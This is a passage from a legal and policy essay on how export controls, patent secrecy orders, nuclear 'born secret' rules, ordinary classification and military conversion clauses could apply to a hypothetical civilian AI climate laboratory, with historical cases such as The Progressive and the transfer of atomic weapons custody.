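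A letter would be much more effective if it arrived before the weights were published. Once they are on the public internet, Commerce's exception for published software should protect anyone who shares them, and a letter could not bring the copies back. The contractor could argue that a ban on publishing violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to defend on that ground because people cannot read them, and these weights belong to the government.

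IEEPA would be more useful against the foreign partners. The president could declare an emergency over Chinese military use of American AI and prohibit dealings with the Chinese university. The contractor would then have to stop joint work and freeze any of the university's money or data that it held. IEEPA exempts informational materials, so the contractor could probably still exchange finished papers with the university, but it could not help the university write new ones. The president would need a more unusual emergency to cut off the Canadian institute, but could do it if the institute shared its results with China.

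Sanctions orders commonly exempt the official business of the federal government, including work by its contractors. The laboratory's collaboration might fit that exemption, so a president who wanted to isolate the laboratory would have to omit the exemption from the order.

None of these orders would conflict with the sample charter sentence that forbids federal officers to use the laboratory for a military purpose. An official who locks out the foreign staff, cuts off a partner or stops a publication is not using the laboratory, so the government would not need to argue that IEEPA or the Export Control Reform Act overrides the charter.

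The government would need the DPA or some other law to make the laboratory do military work, because neither of these statutes clearly lets it order anyone to build a model. But it could still use export licenses to bargain. Commerce can attach conditions to a license, and it could let the 80 scientists return if the laboratory gave Pentagon testers early access to its models. The charter would limit such a deal, because neither the department nor the contractor could lawfully agree to a military use that Congress had banned. However, testing for security flaws might not count as a military use, and the director would have a strong reason to decide that it didn't if a third of the staff were locked out.

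## Patent secrecy orders

A secrecy order withholds a patent and forbids disclosure of the invention, so unlike export controls, it can keep a method from Americans as well as foreigners. Congress first let officials withhold patents in 1917, during the First World War, and officials did so again during the Second. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which President Truman signed in February 1952, made the power permanent, so the government can use it in peacetime without declaring an emergency.

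### From filing to order

Suppose a small Ohio company, with no government money, invents a way for drones to find their position by matching camera images to a map. On March 1, 2027, it files a patent application, which the patent office would normally publish after 18 months.

Screeners at the patent office check patent applications against a list of technologies that military agencies have asked to review. A Pentagon office, the Defense Technology Security Administration, coordinates updates to the list, according to a directive from DoD (2010). Only 25 of the nearly 9,000 patent examiners screen applications, and they spend little more than two minutes on each, according to a court motion by two federal employees' unions described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*.

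If the commissioner for patents thinks publication might harm national security, the commissioner must let the Defense Department and other defense agencies inspect the application. If one of them concludes that disclosure would do harm, the commissioner "shall order that the invention be kept secret" under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*.

Suppose the Air Force reaches that conclusion and the company receives its order on June 10. The patent office can keep examining the application but will not grant the patent. Its *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three kinds of order. The mildest treats the invention as export-controlled data. It expressly allows legitimate business use and disclosure, according to a description of the program from about 1991 posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Another applies the rules for classified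 information. The general secrecy order covers everything else, and its usual wording forbids disclosure to anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the company's own employees.

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces up to $10,000 in fines, two years in prison, or both. The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the company would then lose any claim against the government for compensation.

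The company could not have avoided this by filing in Germany first. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires a license to seek a foreign patent for an invention made in the United States until six months after the inventor files at home. An inventor who files abroad without a license generally forfeits the American patent, and a willful violation carries the same criminal penalties as disclosure. A domestic application counts as a request for the license, but once a secrecy order is in force, the patent office cannot grant one unless the agency behind the order agrees.

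### Yearly renewal and the emergency clause

The company's order expires after a year unless the Air Force tells the patent office that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Air Force can renew it any number of times. In wartime, an order lasts until a year after the fighting ends, and during a national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends.

Truman's 1950 emergency was still in force in the 1970s, so under the emergency clause agencies did not have to renew their secrecy orders each year. They had to start doing so in 1979, after the National Emergencies Act had ended the powers that depended on old declarations.

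Read literally, the clause would make renewal unnecessary today as well, because at least one declared emergency has been in force since 1979. The clause is better read as applying only if the president names it when declaring an emergency, as the National Emergencies Act requires for emergency powers. The patent office still describes renewal as yearly, which suggests it reads the law this way. If a president did name the clause, agencies could skip the annual review, but they already renew nearly every order.

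### Appeals and compensation

The company can petition the patent office to cancel the order, but the office forwards the petition to the agency that requested secrecy. The company can then appeal to the commerce secretary. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimated that the office would receive only five petitions a year to cancel orders and 20 to change them or allow some disclosure.

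The Act does not provide for a court to lift an order. An inventor can still argue that an order is unconstitutional, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to forbid speech in advance. In *Number of Secret Inventions Grew Last Year* (2013), the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood considered orders on private inventors, whose work the government had no part in, particularly vulnerable to such a challenge, but he knew of none that had reached a court.

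The following year, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over secrecy orders on their system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, raising constitutional claims and asking for compensation. In September 2015 the judge dismissed only part of the case. That December the government settled for $63,000, according to documents listed in FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. It also lifted the orders, so the court never decided whether they were constitutional.

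An inventor can seek compensation for damage caused by secrecy and for the government's own use of the invention. The inventor can apply once the patent office says it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. For example, if the Ohio company wants $2 million and the Air Force thinks $400,000 is fair, the Air Force can pay at most $300,000 without a settlement, and the company has to prove its claim to the rest in court.

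Losses from a secrecy order are difficult to prove because the company could not show the invention to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that an inventor could claim for lost financing and licensing deals, but he recovered nothing after trial because his evidence was speculative. *Hornback v. United States* (1994) held that inventors must use the remedy in the Invention Secrecy Act and cannot sue for a taking under the Fifth Amendment instead. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* discusses both cases.

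### How many orders there are

The newest detailed official figures are for fiscal 2024 and appear in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office reports. For fiscal 2025, the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives the total number of orders in force and the number of "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors when the government has no property interest in their work. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web essay that its publisher has evidently updated, gives the numbers of new and canceled orders for fiscal 2025. The difference between those two numbers equals the year's change in the total.

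| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

In their 2025 motion, the unions put the number of orders at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024, when there were 356 new orders. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them. Orders of the classified type, excluding those of foreign origin, rose from 8 to 94. The figures do not include a reason for these changes.

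Secrecy orders are still rare. The patent office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, according to its director's congressional testimony (Squires, 2026). That is roughly 4,700 for every new order. Most orders cover inventions from government laboratories and government-funded contractors, which FAS has described as the government silencing itself. The example laboratory belongs to this group, so its risk is higher than the overall rate.

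No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the official figures do not break the orders down by technology and the current review criteria are secret, as FAS has noted. Computers were on the Pentagon's list of sensitive technologies in 1971 and 2009. By the early 1990s the government was placing orders on private inventors' software and semiconductors.

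### The 1978 encryption orders

The best-known secrecy orders on computing inventions covered two encryption devices and were issued in the spring of 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device that encrypted computer data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, prompted both orders.

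Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the secrecy order on his patent application within about two months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, attributed the order to a bureaucratic mistake. Nicolai's group also went to the press, and the government lifted the order on the group's application that October.

Academic researchers had been openly publishing powerful encryption methods since 1976, so silencing two groups of inventors would have done little to keep the field secret. No court ruled against the NSA, and the law stayed the same. The inventors succeeded because they could embarrass the government without revealing how their devices worked. An AI laboratory could do the same, though a contractor that depends on federal money might be less willing.

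### Why most AI work falls outside the Act

A secrecy order requires a patent application, so a company that never files one is not subject to screening or to an order from the commissioner.

AI developers have good reasons not to file patent applications. An application must explain an invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, while a company can keep its code, training data and model weights as trade secrets. Patents on AI methods can also be hard to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court held that merely applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent. Some researchers publish their methods without seeking a patent.

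A secrecy order would also be a poor way to contain an AI method that several groups are close to finding. The criminal penalty for disclosure applies only to people who know of the order, so a competitor that discovers the same method independently can publish it.

The Act covers harm to national security, not to the economy. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on withholding patents whose publication could harm the country's "economic security", but Congress has not extended the Act that far. The Act does not define national security, so an agency could still argue that the term covers a lead in AI.

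### The laboratory's training method

Suppose 12 of the laboratory's 240 scientists find a way to train a large climate model across many small data centers instead of a single large one. The contractor applies to patent the method. Pentagon officials worry that a hostile country without large data centers could use it to build military AI.

The government will almost certainly have a property interest in the invention, because it will either own the patent or get a free license from the contractor. That makes secrecy easier to impose than it was on the Ohio company. The head of the "interested Government agency" needs to believe only that publication might harm national security, and the Act does not limit this power to defense agencies. The most natural reading is that the laboratory's own civilian department decides. The Pentagon could argue that it is "interested" too, but the president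 could more simply tell the department's secretary to request the order.

If the civilian department requests the secrecy order, the laboratory could be worse off. The patent office uses its general secrecy order for requests from outside the Defense Department, so the laboratory might not get the milder kind, which permits ordinary business disclosure.

The laboratory could keep using the method, because the Act restricts disclosure, not use. The 12 scientists could continue to train climate models with it and discuss it among themselves. Under the usual wording of a general order, they would need permission to explain it to their 228 colleagues or their Canadian partners. Permission might be easy to get inside the laboratory, since the Act exempts federal officers acting within their authority and anyone with their written permission. The secretary probably could not use this exemption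 to publish the method while the order was in force.

The laboratory could probably still release the model's weights, because they would not normally reveal how the scientists had divided the training among data centers. It would have to leave that method out of the accompanying paper. Such omissions may do lasting damage to research. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues found in 2023 that inventions held secret for five years received 45 percent fewer citations on average and did not make up the loss after the orders ended.

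If the contractor owned the patent, it could seek compensation for lost royalties, but not for the government's own use of the method, because the free license would cover that use.

A secrecy order would therefore make the laboratory less open without changing its mission, unless the charter made open publication part of that mission. A charter that required the laboratory to publish its methods would conflict directly with the Act. The laboratory could argue that its charter prevails as the newer, more specific law, but a contractor at risk of prison would want a court to agree before it published.

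The order would not require the laboratory to do military work. But Pentagon reviewers would already have a full description of the method from the application, and, as with the laboratory's patented inventions, the charter might not stop the Air Force from using it. The military could then benefit from the method while the order kept civilian scientists elsewhere from reading about it.

The laboratory could avoid a secrecy order by publishing the method before filing. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to seek a patent, although publishing first forfeits patent rights in many other countries. That loss would matter little to a laboratory devoted to open science. However, the laboratory could publish only if the department allowed it, and the department could instead classify the method without waiting for a patent application. If the contractor then filed for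 a patent, USPTO rules would require it to obtain a secrecy order.

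## Nuclear secrecy from creation and ordinary classification

Outside the patent system, information usually becomes secret when a government official decides that disclosing it would do harm and classifies it under an executive order. Congress instead made nuclear information secret by statute in 1946, in the same law that moved the atomic program from the Army to a civilian commission.

### What Restricted Data covers

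Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data means all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, about producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or about using that material to generate energy. The definition, in section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*), excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The Act defines "design" to include the research data behind a blueprint. Its definition of "atomic weapon" excludes any separable means of transporting or propelling the device, so software that only steers a missile would probably not be Restricted Data.

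No official has to classify this information. As Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002), anything that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". This applies even if the government neither owns the information nor paid for it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would break no law by doing so, but could not legally share it with unauthorized people and might not have the right to keep it.

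In practice, officials still decide what is classified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification reviews it. The director considers, among other things, whether experts already know the information and whether it would help someone build a bomb, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. For private work done without a government contract, the energy secretary or deputy secretary must decide personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for enriching uranium, according to Quist. The regulation does not clearly settle what a private author may do before that decision, although the Act, read literally, already applies.

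These regulations could expire while the Act stays in force. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule giving them a five-year expiry date, which the department can extend. The rule was due to take effect on July 13 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. If the regulations lapsed, nuclear information would still be born secret, but the secretary's personal decision on private work would no longer be required.

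### Declassification, penalties and injunctions

The Energy Department inherited the civilian commission's power to declassify. Under the U.S. Code, it must release data from the category once it determines that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". For data mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, it needs the Defense Department's agreement, and the president decides if the two disagree. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Leaked information remains classified, and people with access may not confirm that it is accurate.

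Under the U.S. Code, anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. The maximum is ten years if the person only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way. Government employees and contractors' staff also commit a lesser offense if they knowingly give the data to someone without authorization, whatever their motive.

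Under the U.S. Code, if the Department of Energy concludes that someone "is about to" violate the Atomic Energy Act, the attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. The government used this power against a magazine in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and read public documents to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the result as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government sued in March 1979, arguing that even if Morland's facts were public, it was dangerous to explain concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

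In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because those papers were historical and because Congress had specifically authorized injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. He also feared that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war.

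The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November.

No higher court decided whether the First Amendment lets the government silence a private author who assembles Restricted Data from public sources. Warren's decision does not bind other courts. As of 2002, Quist knew of no other government lawsuit against a private party over Restricted Data, mainly because others had given in. In 1950, for example, officials asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

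### When an AI model could contain Restricted Data

Restricted Data covers nuclear matters, not AI in general. A better training method or a model that can plan a military campaign falls outside the category unless it reveals something about the Act's three subjects. The regulations also presume that basic science (including mathematics, engineering and biology) and most information about civilian power reactors are unclassified.

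In *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis from Princeton, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. Morland's article was a similar synthesis.

Training data drawn from secret documents is an easier case, because those documents were Restricted Data before anyone trained a model on them. A collection of public documents is harder to judge, because a model might combine individually harmless documents into something new, and some may contain leaked secrets that the government never declassified.

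Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. If published weights contain nuclear secrets that users can retrieve, the model, or the relevant part of it, might be born secret. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the outputs could be born secret.

This distinction is hard to reconcile with the statute, which defines Restricted Data by what it concerns, not by how easily someone can get it. A bomb design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. A filter matters more to whether the company has disclosed anything. On this reading, a private company might unknowingly hold Restricted Data on its servers and break no law until it released the weights or the filter failed. It is also hard to identify which of a model's billions of weights contain the data.

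The company's state of mind also matters, because the main criminal provisions require intent or "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's warnings about nuclear risks could count against it, since Warren seems to have inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article. That would be perverse, because a company that tested its models and published the results would be worse off than one that did no testing. A general warning about future models is also weak evidence of what a developer knew about a particular answer.

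Testing AI models for nuclear secrets is difficult because the government cannot tell most developers exactly which answers are secret without revealing the secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the weapons stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test the company's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds and a regular process that smaller developers can use too.

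The example laboratory could come under the Act by accident if it trained a model of how atmospheric gases absorb laser light and the model also predicted which wavelengths best separate uranium isotopes. Those predictions might be data on producing special nuclear material. Under procedures that Quist described in 2002, research on new separation methods could stay unclassified until it showed a reasonable potential to separate practical quantities. If officials took the same approach, the laboratory's model would become secret only once it was useful for enrichment. The rest of the laboratory's climate work would be unaffected.

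### Proposals to make AI research born secret

Some researchers want a similar category for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme in which agencies could classify dangerous AI research even when private scientists produce it. The scheme would aim to keep methods for building dangerous systems away from criminals and rival governments. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law allows this and that the major questions doctrine would require Congress to authorize it clearly.

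The early history of nuclear research gives the idea some support. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American physicists voluntarily withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and spent the war short of the heavy water they used instead. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American results.

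But Congress could keep nuclear research secret in 1946 because nearly all of it had begun inside one secret government project, and the government also controlled the uranium. AI research is already spread across companies and universities in many countries, and some of it needs only a personal computer. Congress would also struggle to define which AI research to restrict. An early draft of the 1946 act would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only technical know-how. Congress dropped the distinction, and one witness said that the two ran together "in indescribable confusion". A paper on training a model more cheaply would be just as hard to classify as one or the other.

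The main constitutional objection is that the scheme would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher treat this as the test that a ban on publishing AI research would have to pass. They doubt that speculative risks would meet it, because in *The Progressive* the government could point to the known power of hydrogen bombs.

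Mark and Scher see several possible replies. Congress could write the law to justify the restraint, presumably by limiting it to research that is demonstrably dangerous. It could also regulate the release of models rather than the publication of research. A court might treat a licensing system as a different kind of restraint and accept it if the standards were clear, decisions were quick, judges could review them and the government had to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher also doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, because weights are instructions to a machine. And in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for terrorist groups without proof that any particular lesson would lead to an attack.

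These replies support a licensing law better than a rule that makes AI research secret from creation. *Holder* concerned help to listed terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject. A court might uphold an order against a paper that explained, step by step, how to make a model design a deadly virus, but it would probably not uphold a law that made every advance in training methods secret from creation. The objection is also much weaker for research that the government owns, so the example laboratory would be easier to silence than a university.

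### Ordinary classification

The government has a simpler way to keep the laboratory's work secret. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which the Code of Federal Regulations still cited in July 2026, sets the general rules for classifying information. An official with classification authority must find that the information concerns a listed subject and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The listed subjects include scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security, a category broad enough to cover much AI research.

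The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. The table compares the order with the nuclear category.

| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Executive Order 13526 |
| Subject | Nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and nuclear energy | Listed national security subjects, including science and technology |
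| Start of secrecy | When the information comes into existence | When an official decides |
| Private work with no government tie | Covered | Not covered |
| End of secrecy | When officials declassify it | On a date or event the official sets, usually within 25 years |
| Who can change the basic rules | Congress | The president |

A private company that trains a model with its own money can therefore ignore the order, unless it does the work for the government. The example laboratory cannot, because the department owns its models and the contractor produces its results for the department. Nearly everything the scientists make therefore meets the ownership test. The energy secretary already has authority to classify. If the laboratory belonged to another department whose head lacked that authority, the department could send the work to an agency that had it.

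Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and they may not classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". They are also not supposed to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The rule on basic research would protect a paper on cloud formation, but it might not protect a model that predicted fog over any airfield in the world three weeks ahead, since an air force could use it to plan strikes.

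### The policy on fundamental research

Scientists would probably appeal to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to industrial development or work that a company keeps for itself. If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government is supposed to classify it rather than invent looser restrictions.

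The directive therefore protects the laboratory from some kinds of pressure but not from classification. An official who asked the scientists to keep an unclassified method quiet would be departing from the policy, but the policy would let the official classify the method as Secret if it met the order's conditions. The directive also tells agencies to consider classification before they award research money, which might give the contractor some warning.

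NSDD-189 is only a presidential policy, and another president can replace it without asking Congress. Scientists could not easily enforce it in court either.

### What happens when the laboratory's model becomes secret

Suppose the department classifies the airfield model's weights and training method as Secret. The laboratory has 240 scientists, including 80 foreign nationals without permanent residence. Suppose the other 160 are 20 permanent residents and 140 citizens, and 30 of the citizens already have suitable security clearances from earlier jobs.

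Only citizens can normally get a clearance, though agencies can give a foreigner limited access in rare cases. The 20 permanent residents, whom export controls would not have restricted, would lose access along with the other 80 noncitizens. The 110 citizens without clearances would have to apply and wait for background checks, which can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). At first, only the 30 of 240 scientists who already had clearances could work on the model, and only if they needed the information for their jobs.

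Recruitment would suffer for longer. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China. Those who have become American citizens could apply for clearances, but some might fail the background check and others might prefer to work for a company that let them publish.

The damage would depend on how much the department classified. Sella Nevo, lead author on a RAND report about protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that even the strictest security would not require a whole organization to work in a sealed building, because most staff do not need direct access to the weights. The other 210 scientists could continue ordinary climate research if the department classified only the airfield model, but they would have little left to work with if it also classified the shared training software.

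Dividing a laboratory this way can slow the secret work too. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for secrecy, told the Senate in 1945 that compartments had kept American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who could share their findings with each other, worked it out the following year. Quist found that civilian scientific administrators introduced these compartments before the Army took over, partly to persuade the military that academics could keep secrets. The example laboratory's managers might do the same to keep the Pentagon from demanding control.

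The scientists could no longer publish the method or show the weights to their Canadian partners. Those with access would have to sign nondisclosure agreements, which courts enforce. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A scientist who left the example laboratory for a university could not publish the method there.

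Classification would also leave fewer people able to check what the laboratory was doing. Outside scientists could not test the model, and journalists who requested its records would face the exemption for classified information. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do, and a science committee may have few cleared aides. General Kenneth Nichols, second in command of the Manhattan Project, later wrote that such secrecy was "essential to avoid interference" with such a command. Quist takes this as a hint that the wartime rules served a purpose besides national security.

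### A civilian laboratory with secret results

Classifying the airfield model would not violate the sample charter's ban on military use. The scientists could keep improving their forecasts, and the department could truthfully call the work civilian. But airlines and farmers could no longer see the forecasts. Most people with both a clearance and a reason to read them would work for the military or the intelligence agencies.

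The people cleared to read classified forecasts might gradually change the laboratory's work without anyone ordering it. If the Air Force praised the forecasts for airfields and nobody else could comment on the ones for farmland, a director seeking next year's budget would have a reason to favor the airfield forecasts. If the charter covered only the use of the laboratory's facilities, the Air Force could argue that reading a forecast didn't violate it. A charter that also covered the results would answer that argument, but the people best placed to notice a violation would have to keep the details secret. If someone did sue, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can sometimes end a case.

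A statutory charter that required the laboratory to publish its models would give it a better defense, because a statute outranks an executive order. The president's lawyers would reply that the power to protect military secrets comes from the Constitution. They would cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which a worker lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court said that the president's authority over such information does not depend on Congress, but also that courts are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A clear duty to publish would be such a provision, at least for ordinary scientific results.

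The same clause would be less effective against the Restricted Data rules, which are also statutory. A judge would be unlikely to read a general duty to publish climate research as permission to publish a new way of enriching uranium.

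## Clauses that move civilian services to military duty

The powers covered so far come from general laws, which apply to a civilian program whether or not its charter mentions them. Some civilian bodies are also governed by a conversion clause in their own law that lets the president move the body or its assets to military service. A president using such a clause doesn't have to argue that another statute overrides the charter, because the charter itself grants the power.

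The table compares four examples. The Public Health Service's commissioned corps is made up of uniformed health officers. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, has its own ships and a small officer corps. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear program from 1947 until the mid-1970s.

| Body | When the president can act | What moves | When it returns | Past use |
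|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | At any time | The whole service, under Navy command | When the president orders it | 1917–1919, 1941–1946 |
| Public Health Service corps | In war or a proclaimed defense emergency | The officers' legal status | When the war or emergency ends, or earlier if the president chooses | 1945–1952 |
| NOAA | In a national emergency the president judges sufficient | Chosen ships, equipment, stations and officers | When the president thinks the emergency is over | Both world wars, under a predecessor agency |
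| Atomic Energy Commission | At any time | Nuclear materials and weapons | No provision for return | 1950–1967 |

### Who decides, and when

The Coast Guard's clause has the broadest trigger. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard*, the service operates as part of the Navy "when the President directs", even without a war or an emergency. President Franklin Roosevelt transferred it on November 1, 1941, five weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress can also order the transfer in a declaration of war. Until 2006, any declaration of war transferred the Coast Guard automatically.

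The Public Health Service is a closer comparison for a civilian laboratory than the Coast Guard, which is legally a military service at all times, even inside the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Code's *Use of Service in time of war or emergency* (2016) lets the president declare the Service's commissioned corps a military service by executive order, in wartime or in a proclaimed "emergency involving the national defense".

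President Truman made the corps military in June 1945, weeks before the Second World War ended. It stayed military for seven years, partly because the formal state of war with Japan lasted until April 1952. Congress then kept the power in force through a series of short extensions. On July 3, 1952, it renewed some of the president's other wartime powers but left this one out, according to the National Library of Medicine. The corps lost its military status during the Korean War because Congress had never declared that war and the clause did not cover emergencies until Congress added them in 1956.

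NOAA's clause applies "whenever in the judgment of the President a sufficient national emergency exists", according to the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with and transfer to military departments*. The president probably has to declare an emergency and name the clause, even though that wording seems to require only a private judgment. Congress re-enacted the clause in 2002 without exempting it from the National Emergencies Act, which requires both steps.

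### What moves, and how it comes back

When the Coast Guard transfers to the Navy, it takes orders from the Navy secretary, who can change its operations to match the Navy's. Under a neighboring section of the law, if Congress lifts a restriction on the Navy for the length of a war or emergency, the Coast Guard is freed from it too. If the example laboratory's charter had a similar section, Congress could loosen the firewall through a law about Navy purchasing that didn't mention the laboratory.

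The Public Health Service clause changes the officers' legal status, but they keep working for the Service unless the president directs otherwise. The president can put them under military law, so an officer who disobeyed an order could face a court-martial. The same section also lets the president use the entire Service, including its civilian staff, however he thinks best in a war or any proclaimed emergency.

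NOAA's clause is narrower. The agency stays in the Commerce Department, and the military pays for whatever it borrows. NOAA's *Department of Defense* (1971) sets out regulations that the Commerce and Defense Departments agreed on. They require an inventory of transferred property, and the military must return each item "in as good condition as when transferred", apart from ordinary wear, or replace it.

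These rules work for a ship because the Navy no longer has it after returning it. They would not work for an AI model, because the military could return the laboratory's weights in perfect condition and keep a copy.

The NOAA regulations also show that a conversion clause can affect a civilian body in peacetime. They set up a joint board that meets every year to plan for the agency's wartime duties, and require NOAA to coordinate its programs with the Pentagon's as part of that planning. A laboratory with a similar clause might have Pentagon planners at its meetings long before any war.

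### How the Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of the bombs

In 1945, Congress considered a bill that could have put military officers in the top two posts of a new atomic energy agency, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. Congress instead put five civilian commissioners in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission. However, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) required a member of the armed forces to lead the commission's Division of Military Application and set up a Military Liaison Committee to connect the commission to the services.

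Section 6 of the Act let the president direct the AEC to deliver nuclear materials or weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". He could do this without a war or an emergency, in any quantity, and without a vote by the commissioners.

The AEC took over the existing bombs at the end of 1946, and military leaders soon wanted them back. They argued that the people who would use the weapons in battle had to know how to handle and repair them. The director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the dispute in detail.

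In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused and said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". He did not doubt that he could transfer them, but he wrote to Forrestal that he did not feel justified in doing so. Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the November election.

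Civilian custody of atomic bombs already depended on the military in practice. By 1950, one permanent storage site had 11 Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) employees and about 500 military personnel. The military personnel inspected and maintained the bombs under the AEC's supervision because the AEC did not have enough staff to do the work alone.

The transfers began that summer, after the Korean War broke out. The bombs of the time had a removable nuclear core, so a president could send the rest of the weapon abroad and leave the core with the AEC.

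| Date | President's decision | Total stockpile on June 30 that year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Truman sends non-nuclear parts to Britain and other locations | About 300 |
| April 1951 | Truman transfers the first nuclear cores, for storage on Guam | 438 |
| September 1952 | Truman approves military custody of weapons overseas, and of as many at home as readiness requires | 832 |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower approves more cores for ships and for bases the United States controls | 1,161 |
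| August 1955 | Eisenhower keeps weapons above 600 kilotons in AEC custody, even at military bases | 2,280 |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers those large weapons too, leaving the military with about 82 percent of the stockpile | 12,305 |
| February 1967 | Johnson transfers the remaining finished weapons | About 31,000 |

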